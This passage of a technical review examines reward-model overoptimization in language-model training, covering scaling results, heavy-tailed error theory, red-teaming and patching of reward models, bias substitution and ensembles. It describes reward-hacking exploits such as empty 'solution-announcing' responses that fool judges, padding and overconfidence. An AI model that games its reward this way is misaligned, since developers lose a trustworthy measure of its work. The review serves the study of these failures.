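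Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly. They are weaker evidence for the square root, although tests on the larger proxies favoured it when the labels were free of noise.

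Fixing a reward model with more data looks difficult. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%, and doubling its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool instead of training policies, so their results can't show what happens when a policy learns to write something the starting model would almost never produce. They also used no human labels.

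### When the more accurate judge trains a worse policy

If test accuracy predicted how well a reward model would hold up in training, developers could at least choose between reward models by testing them. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar relationship under best-of-n, where proxies that did equally well on held-out comparisons tended to hold up equally well, whatever their size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a different pattern among language-model judges.

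The study used creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from pairs of Reddit stories and correctly predicted which story had more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. Two kinds of smaller judge, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from its verdicts. "Answer-only" judges gave a verdict at once, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first. On stories written by people, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size.

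Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual version of that scale, the higher-rated policy would win about 67% of comparisons. The lead exceeded the estimated statistical uncertainty in five of the eight settings.

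Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A thinking judge with 4 billion parameters reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet training with the 250-step version produced the stronger policy. In another experiment, a policy trained with a judge of this kind peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with the untuned version of the judge had reached 542.

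Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The best judge for a 4-billion-parameter policy was the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. This is evidence against the idea that a judge can be kept small enough to verify, at least in creative writing.

Policy size also mattered more than in the 2022 experiments. With a thinking judge, the largest policy (8 billion parameters) peaked after about 130 steps, while one half that size peaked after about 320. The two smallest were still near their peaks when the experiment ended at around 460 steps. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But the two results do not strictly contradict each other, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured divergence.

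The two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, so reasoning may not explain the difference in their results. The gold judge was also an answer-only model from the same family, and it may have rated policies higher when they had learned from similar judges. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line, yet the gold judge still rated them highly. A different, much larger judge preferred the answer-only policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with chance. The results give good reason not to choose a judge on test accuracy alone, but it remains unclear which kind of judge leads to better stories.

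### Heavy-tailed errors

The measured curves come from particular reward models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied in theory what kinds of error would make optimization fail. They treated the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and error, and found that the outcome depends largely on how often extreme errors occur.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$, for every $t$ above 1. Errors above 1,000 are then one in a billion, and they average 1,500. A policy that wrote such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average score by about 15. The KL divergence would be only

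$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}.$$

The other 99% of responses would be no better than before. The policy could raise the average score by the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats if it wrote responses with errors above a million once in every 100,000 attempts. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, such a small change in the policy cannot improve it much.

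Light-tailed errors are much harder to exploit. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, raising the average error by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least about 12 nats. Kwa and colleagues also identify a favourable case, in which the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. If both are normally distributed, for example, harder optimization keeps improving true quality, as it did when we chose the best of 100 answers.

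To find out which case applies, they scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each of two open reward models, which have 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. These rewards looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. An optimizer that searched for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme enough to change the conclusion. The best string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

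If errors are light-tailed, the fall in true quality in the experiments by Gao and colleagues needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality are not independent, although they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. They describe a case in which quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds a normally distributed error with variance 4 to the scores of answers with quality between −1 and 1.

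In this case, the reward model's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly every answer that scores above 8 is a middling one with a large positive error, because answers with a true quality of 8 are tens of billions of times rarer than middling answers with errors that large. However high we set the threshold, the average quality of the answers that pass stays at 1 or below, so optimization soon stops finding better answers.

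### A small average error can cause a large loss

A reward model can also be almost perfectly accurate on average and still lead to a terrible policy. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 responses. The answer's true quality is −10, but the reward model scores it +10. The reward model scores every other response correctly, and the best of them scores 2.

The average error over the starting policy's responses is 20/10,000, or 0.002 points, and the reward model ranks about 99.98% of random pairs correctly. But the policy that maximises the score gives the harmful answer every time. Its regret, the shortfall in true reward from the best possible policy, is 12 points.

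This failure requires strong optimization. Best-of-16 would include the harmful answer in only 0.16% of attempts, whereas best-of-10,000 would include it in 63% and choose it every time it appeared. Best-of-$n$ can make a response at most $n$ times as likely, because a response can win only if it is drawn. Selection can therefore increase the average size of the error by at most a factor of $n$. In this example, the resulting bound is 0.032 points for best-of-16, which is a useful guarantee, but 20 points for best-of-10,000, which guarantees almost nothing.

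More comparisons help only if they include the responses that optimization will favour. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Even in this simple setting, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which assumes the worst where the data are inconclusive, succeeds if the data cover the relevant responses well enough. A developer cannot easily confirm this coverage, because which responses are relevant depends on how training changes the policy.

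### Whether training amounts to an attack

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares training against a reward model to computer security, where a system has to withstand someone looking for its flaws. It argues that when a reward model supplies the training signal, the policy is trained in part to exploit it. On this view, a model that only inspects the finished policy is less exposed, because its mistakes do not feed back into training.

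The essay's evidence that machine-learning systems are easy to exploit comes mainly from deliberate attacks. In one, researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won 97% of its games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This is good evidence that excellent average performance can hide serious flaws, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers had set out to find those flaws.

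Some alignment researchers reject the comparison between the training algorithm and a human attacker. An attacker studies a system, anticipates its defences and wants it to fail, while the algorithm only adjusts parameters in whatever direction raises the score. It would remove an exploit just as readily if the exploit lowered the score. A policy shaped by reward also doesn't have to want reward. A policy that pads its answers may have acquired only a habit of padding, with no representation of the reward model.

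They also point out that developers need a good policy at the end, not a reward model that can withstand unlimited optimization. Developers can stop early, collect fresh human judgements on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue. The reward model then only has to be accurate near the current policy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final true reward, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that the benefits shrink as the rounds continue.

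The experiments support part of each position. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even with policies they considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The damage therefore doesn't require a deliberate adversary, and the security comparison rests mainly on that point. But true reward also followed smooth curves with a predictable peak, and a developer can plan for those far more easily than for a human attacker.

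Training and an attacker also differ in which responses they can reach. The high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of about 1 in $10^{582}$ under the starting model. A policy would never write it by chance, so training could not directly reinforce it, but an attacker who can submit any input could simply submit it. Training searches a much smaller set of responses, though that set shifts as the policy changes. Each step starts from where the last one ended, so a series of small, likely changes can lead to text that the original model would almost never have written.

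There is less evidence about whether policies come to pursue reward as a goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues audited a language model that did aim to exploit reward-model biases, but they had deliberately trained it to have that objective. Their experiment shows that a model can acquire such an objective, but not that ordinary training produces one.

The dispute matters less for verification than for predicting how a reward model will fail. A test on typical responses cannot guarantee accuracy on responses chosen for their scores, whether a hostile agent or a simple algorithm chooses them. But if a policy can work out what its reward model rewards and plan accordingly, the failure may be sudden, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves might then no longer hold.

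## Red-teaming and patching reward models

Developers who cannot prove that a reward model is accurate can still test it. Testing it on a random sample of responses gives an upper bound on how often it fails on responses of that kind. Developers can also red-team the model, which means deliberately searching for failures, and retrain it on the failures they find.

### What random tests can establish

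Suppose a developer draws 10,000 responses at random from the starting policy, and careful readers find no bad responses that the reward model scored highly. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. For $p = 0.0003$ that is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, $n$ tests without a failure give an upper limit of about $3/n$ at the same confidence level.

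A training run may draw ten million responses. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, about 3,000 of them would be failures, and the optimizer could reinforce any of these. To lower this estimate to one failure, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure. At a minute per test, this would take one reader about 250 working years.

The failure rate also changes during training. Under the standard objective, with its penalty of $\alpha$ per nat of KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and failures score 1 point more than all other responses. The probability of a failure is then multiplied by about 22,000 relative to other responses, which raises failures from 0.03% of the output to 87%. Training may stop well before it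 reaches that policy, but the developer's limit of 0.03% applied only to the starting policy.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

A benchmark score gives less assurance than these random tests. RewardBench 2, the standard benchmark, has 1,865 cases, and in most of them the reward model must pick the one good response out of four (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Even a perfect score would only show that the failure rate on such cases is below about 1.6 in 1,000, and several of the reward models discussed earlier scored between 70% and 74%. The responses also come from a fixed set of language models, so they cannot include what a new policy learns to write during training.

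A benchmark could still be useful for choosing between reward models if higher scores went with better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found the opposite among the top reward models, where a higher score on the original RewardBench went with a worse policy after training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, on which reward models score about 20 points lower, and reports that its scores correlate highly with performance in later use.

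Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) review other evidence in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The most systematic experiment they found is by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and then optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Adding more responses to each test prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

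These correlations are high enough to make a benchmark useful for rejecting a bad reward model. They are probably lower among the best reward models, whose scores are closer together than those of models deliberately trained on noisy labels. In a 2024 comparison of four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. But the policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs, so chance could explain the order.

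Malik and colleagues found that a reward model with a high score may train a policy badly if the two are built from different base models. A developer therefore has to test a reward model with the policy it will train, which no public leaderboard can do in advance.

Newer benchmarks include failures that training is likely to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one response is good and the other imitates one of 13 known ways of winning undeserved reward. Testing the study's eight reward models on these pairs revealed severe failures in particular categories. Such a test is better than an average over ordinary responses, but it covers only the tricks its designers knew about.

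### Searching for faults and retraining

To red-team a reward model, a person or a program searches for responses that score highly but look bad. People or a stronger judge confirm which ones are bad. The developer then adds those to the training data as examples of what to reject, retrains the reward model and repeats the search.

Ordinary training sometimes exposes a reward model's faults without deliberate red-teaming. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a fault they noticed when one of their training runs collapsed. A 72-billion-parameter language model was judging whether the policy's answers matched a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and most were phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge accepted them, although having a reference answer should have made its task fairly easy.

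Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten such empty responses, some of them only punctuation. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The last three rows of the table show the same 7-billion-parameter model at different stages of training.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
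| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on those and 20,000 empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For the final version, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. Ordinary training as a judge had already cut the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding these examples cut it to 0.1%. On normal grading, the extra examples lowered agreement with human graders only from 0.91 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

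The remaining false-positive rate of 2.9% is far above the 3 in 10,000 of the earlier example, but it may still be low enough. A policy that gave the same empty response to every question would earn a reward at most 2.9% of the time, so it would do better by trying to answer if it could solve more than that share of the questions. Against the 72-billion-parameter judge, it could earn more by giving the empty response on some sets of questions. A patch can therefore work without removing a fault completely, provided that trying to answer earns more reward than exploiting the fault. On very hard questions, which the policy almost never solves, even a small false-positive rate might be enough for the empty response to earn more.

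The repair also generalised. The new training examples were whole sentences and included none of the ten test responses, yet the false-positive rate for a blank response on one set of general questions fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. But all the test responses had no substantive content, so the results don't show how the judge treats a long, fluent answer with a mistake in the middle.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built a more general search by training a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. A large disagreement suggests that the response is unusual and that one of the two models has misjudged it. Using a gold model to measure quality, the researchers found that disagreement barely correlated with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05) but had a strong negative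 correlation for the search's responses (−0.70). They could therefore label the search's responses as bad without paying people to read them.

Their results are attack success rates, which cannot be compared with the false-positive rates above. An attack succeeds if the reward model prefers the one of two responses that a judge considers worse. When people judged, a search designed to find these faults succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases against three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters respectively. Policies that had trained for too long against the same reward models succeeded in only 18% to 24% of cases.

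Confirming the faults can also be difficult. A 405-billion-parameter language model judged only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model successful, while people judged 83% successful. The language model had to give the same verdict with the two responses in either order, and this stricter rule may explain part of the gap. But Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool language-model judges. A red team that relies on such a judge could dismiss real faults.

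Bukharin and colleagues repaired the reward models they had trained themselves by adding about 1,000 of the bad responses to the preference data, training a new reward model from scratch and repeating the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. The repaired model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer who checked only this benchmark would have missed most of the benefit.

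The method roughly tripled the computation required. Adding many more than 1,000 bad responses made the trained policy worse, possibly because the responses were too alike. The search cannot find a response that both reward models overrate, so faults could still have remained when it stopped finding new ones.

Two projects have extended this work. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained with the resulting reward models stayed closer to the starting model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. The benefits were again larger than fixed tests of the reward models suggested. *ARES* (2026) repairs the reward model and the policy together, and reports that the score on an adversarial version of a safety test rose from 78.7 to 94.8.

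### When one correction causes another fault

When a developer retrains a policy to stop it from exploiting one bias, training can also push it towards another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrated it with a length penalty. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response, with four runs at each penalty.

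After training the policies, the researchers asked each one 1,000 trivia questions and had it state how likely its answer was to be right. Another language model graded the answers. The researchers also gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test and measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
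|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Trivia answers correct | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but at 8 points the policy also became more confident and made more factual errors, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Sycophancy, measured by the abandoned answers, did not change significantly, and neither did multiple-choice accuracy. At 4 points, the changes in confidence and trivia accuracy were close to or within the statistical uncertainty. Without a penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes.

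Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words and which reward models tend to score lower. This is plausible, but they did not directly test whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores in these runs. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap between them came from the drop in accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that correcting for length can seriously worsen other behavior, but weaker evidence that the policy replaced one rewarded habit with another. It covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

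Their mathematical model shows how the exchange could occur. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations, and that all three follow normal distributions in the starting policy's responses. If a developer removes length from the reward, the average of any other feature $j$ in the optimized policy changes by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\, j)}{\alpha}.$$

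With $\alpha = 1$, suppose length has a correlation of −0.3 with confidence and 0.2 with quality. Removing length then raises average confidence by 0.3 and lowers average quality by 0.2. If the correlation with quality were −0.2, the same correction would raise quality. These effects depend on covariances in the starting policy's responses, which a benchmark made from other responses doesn't contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that every result on such a benchmark can be identical whether the correction succeeds, shifts the bias or does harm, even if the benchmark includes a perfect measure of quality for every response.

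A second experiment tested two published corrections for length on five reward models, using best-of-64 with the corrected scores. The first correction estimates how the score varies with length over many prompts and subtracts that trend. On one set of prompts, this cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-64 only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On maths questions, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

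The second method, an edit by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's activations. On the same general prompts, it brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models. The chosen responses improved for four of the models and got worse for the fifth. So a correction does not have to cause harm, though Lamparth and colleagues did not measure in this experiment whether other biases had grown.

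Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting a bias in preference training. None had enough published evidence to show that it removed the bias without strengthening another. For five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting. For another twelve, tests showed that the trained policy had improved but covered too few of its other habits. For the remaining thirteen, the policy's true quality was not measured. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing a policy against each corrected reward model, then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This would detect one measured habit replacing another, but not a shift to an unmeasured habit.

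### Finding and patching flaws in computer security

Computer security went through a similar period. Walker (1980), in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, recounts how groups called tiger teams began trying to break into commercial computer systems in the late 1960s. They broke into every system they tried. By the early 1970s, engineers had long lists of the methods that worked, and programs that searched code for conditions that often indicated a flaw.

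Walker, who worked at the US Department of Defense, thought these tools were useful, partly because programmers could learn from them what to avoid in new code. But a search that finds nothing cannot show that a system deserves trust, because there may always be "one remaining flaw that has not yet been discovered". A single flaw was also more serious than a weak lock on a building. A lock only has to delay a burglar until a guard arrives, but an intruder who knows of a computer flaw can use it quickly and repeatedly with little risk of detection.

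This experience led the US Air Force to ask for the provable kernel described at the start. Walker did not expect the kernel to be perfectly secure, but its advantage was that engineers could list the remaining weaknesses, such as errors in the specification or the compiler, and judge how serious each was.

Like Walker's intruder, a policy that comes across a fault during training can exploit it repeatedly, over millions of later responses. A developer may notice the problem if the run collapses, as Zhao and colleagues did, but a policy that gradually becomes overconfident is much harder to spot. The Air Force could respond to the limits of patching by changing the design, because its engineers could state what a kernel should do. Developers of reward models have no such specification, so the Air Force's experience is a good reason to doubt patching but does not supply a replacement.

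### Whether the faults run out

Supporters of red-teaming can answer that a reward model's many faults may fall into a few kinds. For instance, there are endless ways to pad an answer, but a reward model that has learned to ignore padding no longer rewards any of them. If so, retraining on a few examples of each kind would also remove faults that nobody had found. The comparison with the tiger teams would then be too pessimistic, because an operating system's flaws are often unrelated mistakes in separate lines of code, and fixing one may not fix any others.

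Some of the evidence supports this view. After Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge on sentences, it also rejected punctuation. *HARVE* used a small set of example pairs to find several activation directions associated with undeserved reward in a reward model, then removed the model's sensitivity to them without retraining. This made eight reward models more robust and worked better than fine-tuning them. If each exploit had its own unrelated cause, such a small set of examples should have helped much less.

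Bukharin and colleagues, however, found a different weakness in each of the three leading reward models. Attacks on one model partly worked on the other two, but attacks did not transfer between those two, even though both came from the same company. A list of one reward model's faults may therefore be of little use for the next. Because of bias substitution, a repair can also create a problem that did not exist when the red team began.

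Counting the faults by kind would help show whether a search has found most of the kinds it can reach. If it has found $N$ faults, and $s$ of them are the only example of their kind, the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is roughly $s/N$. If 2 of 200 faults are the only example of their kind, the chance is about 1%, which suggests that the search has nearly exhausted the kinds it can reach. If 40 are, the chance is 20%, and the red team should expect many more kinds. Someone has to decide what counts as a kind, preferably before the search begins, because a broad enough definition would make any list look complete.

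This estimate applies only to faults that the same search could find. In a stronger test, new teams would attack the repaired reward model with different methods and record how much effort it takes to find each new kind of fault. Developers could also train policies from several starting models against it, continue past the usual stopping point and have people judge the highest-scoring responses. If there are only a few kinds of fault, finding a new one should take much more effort after each round of repair, and the new policies should reveal little that the red teams missed. If new kinds keep turning up with about the same effort, or each repair introduces more, then patching has no natural end. The two rounds that Bukharin and colleagues ran cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they used the same kind of search to find the faults and to check the repairs.

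## Using several reward models instead of one

Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model to expose the mistakes of the first. A developer can also use several reward models during training and combine their scores, so that an answer has to score well on more than one. Engineers often use redundancy like this when no single part is reliable enough.

Suppose three components each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent. Two or more will fail together about 3 times in a million, so a majority vote is over 300 times as reliable as one component. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three. The vote then fails about 100 times in a million, so it is only about ten times as reliable as one component.

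Independent failure is a reasonable assumption for hardware that wears out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this assumption does not automatically hold for software, where failures come from design faults. A reward model's mistakes come from its training rather than from wear, so models with similar training may make the same ones.

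### What correlation does to an average

Suppose $k$ reward models score an answer, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With $\rho = 0.6$, five models reduce the variance to 0.68 of one model's, and the typical error (the square root of the variance) to about 82%. No number of models can reduce the typical error below about 77%. Five independent models would reduce it to 45%.

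In the earlier example, where quality and error both had variance 1, a single reward model chose its top-rated answer out of 100, and the chosen answer had an average quality of 1.77. Five models with $\rho = 0.6$ would raise that average to 1.94, and an unlimited number would raise it to only 1.98. Five independent models would raise it to 2.29, out of a possible 2.5.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

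Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. This technique, called N-version programming, runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether the versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already undergone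 several million tests.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

Some of the shared faults were reasoning errors that several people made separately. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its results. Versions from both universities shared faults, so one school's teaching was not the cause.

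Voting still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that groups of three versions failed on average 0.004% of the time, about one-seventeenth as often as a single version. But if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have cut the failure rate more than 600-fold. Critics blamed the correlated failures on the students' development methods. A NASA-led group later tested 20 programs developed by a method closer to the one the critics favoured and also found that failures were not independent.

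These engineers had a specification and a gold program, so they could count the coincident failures. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

### Combining the scores of several reward models

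Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine reward models' scores. The first takes the average, and the second takes the lowest score. The third, uncertainty weighting, starts with the average and subtracts a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. The table applies each rule to three invented answers, using a quarter of the scores' variance as the penalty in uncertainty weighting.

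| Answer | Five models' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fools every model | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average ranks the answer that fools one model above the honest answer, but the two cautious rules do not. All three rules rank the answer that fools every model above the honest answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, summarise the 2023 experiments as showing that cautious rules can substantially reduce overoptimization, particularly when the preference labels contain errors.

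Those experiments used artificial labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels for two of their three tasks and also examined where the differences between models come from. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

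The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to score each other's top answers too highly.

Comparisons leave a constant $c(x)$ undetermined for each prompt. If each reward model has its own constant, a model may give the lowest score only because its constant is the lowest. Before combining scores, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

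Ensembles of five models with different pretraining did best. When the 3-billion-parameter ensembles selected summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy in 90% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell as training continued. This happened most often with single reward models, and it happened with differently pretrained ensembles only at the smallest size. A separate language-model judge, not trained on the same preference data, detected more of these declines.

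Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded:

- In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

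In the training data, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and each reward model extended that preference to summaries far longer than any in the data. Using different random seeds could not remove this pattern, because every model learned it from the data.

### Common and judge-specific error

Afrin and Shihab separate these two kinds of mistake mathematically. Once the scores are on a common scale and any constant for the prompt is gone, they can be written in the simplest case as

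$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is an error specific to judge $j$. If these errors are independent of each other, averaging $k$ judges leaves an error with variance $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/k$. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores across the judges, is $\frac{k-1}{k}\mathrm{Var}(u)$. It does not contain $c$ at all.

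Disagreement therefore measures the kind of error that averaging reduces. In the example with five models and $\rho = 0.6$, the shared error makes up 0.60 of the remaining variance of 0.68, so about 88% of the ensemble's overrating of its chosen answer comes from mistakes that cause no disagreement. Disagreement is still useful for finding mistakes specific to individual models, as it was in the search by Bukharin and colleagues.

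More sophisticated statistics cannot recover the error that judges share from their scores alone. If five judges each give an answer 5 points, it may be worth 5, or it may be worth 2 and all five may have overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot distinguish such cases in general, because any shared error can be relabelled as quality without changing the scores. To tell them apart, a developer needs outside evidence of quality or a justified assumption about how the errors arise.

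If a developer uses a stronger judge as the standard and subtracts its score from the score of each judge in the ensemble, any mistake by the stronger judge appears in all the differences. That mistake looks exactly like an error shared by the ensemble. Using two standards can correct for this if their errors are independent, which is most plausible when they work differently, as an exact test and a learned judge do.

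### A guarantee for a finite search

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much quality an ensemble can lose when it picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers. If $v$ bounds the spread of the error in the average score, the chosen answer's quality falls short of the best available answer's, on average, by at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

With the five models of our example, $v$ is 0.68. For 100 answers the bound is about 5.0 points, but the actual shortfall is only 0.57. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. The formula is more useful for comparing changes than for predicting the loss. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the bound by 41%, which more than cancels the 23% reduction possible with an unlimited number of models at $\rho = 0.6$.

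The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Extreme errors must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution, which excludes the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues studied. The errors must average zero over the answers the search draws from, apart from an offset shared by all answers to the same prompt. If the search adapts to earlier scores, both conditions must still hold given the search's history. A policy that learns from the scores can break this last requirement by moving towards answers the judges overrate. The guarantee therefore suits best-of-n much better than reinforcement learning.

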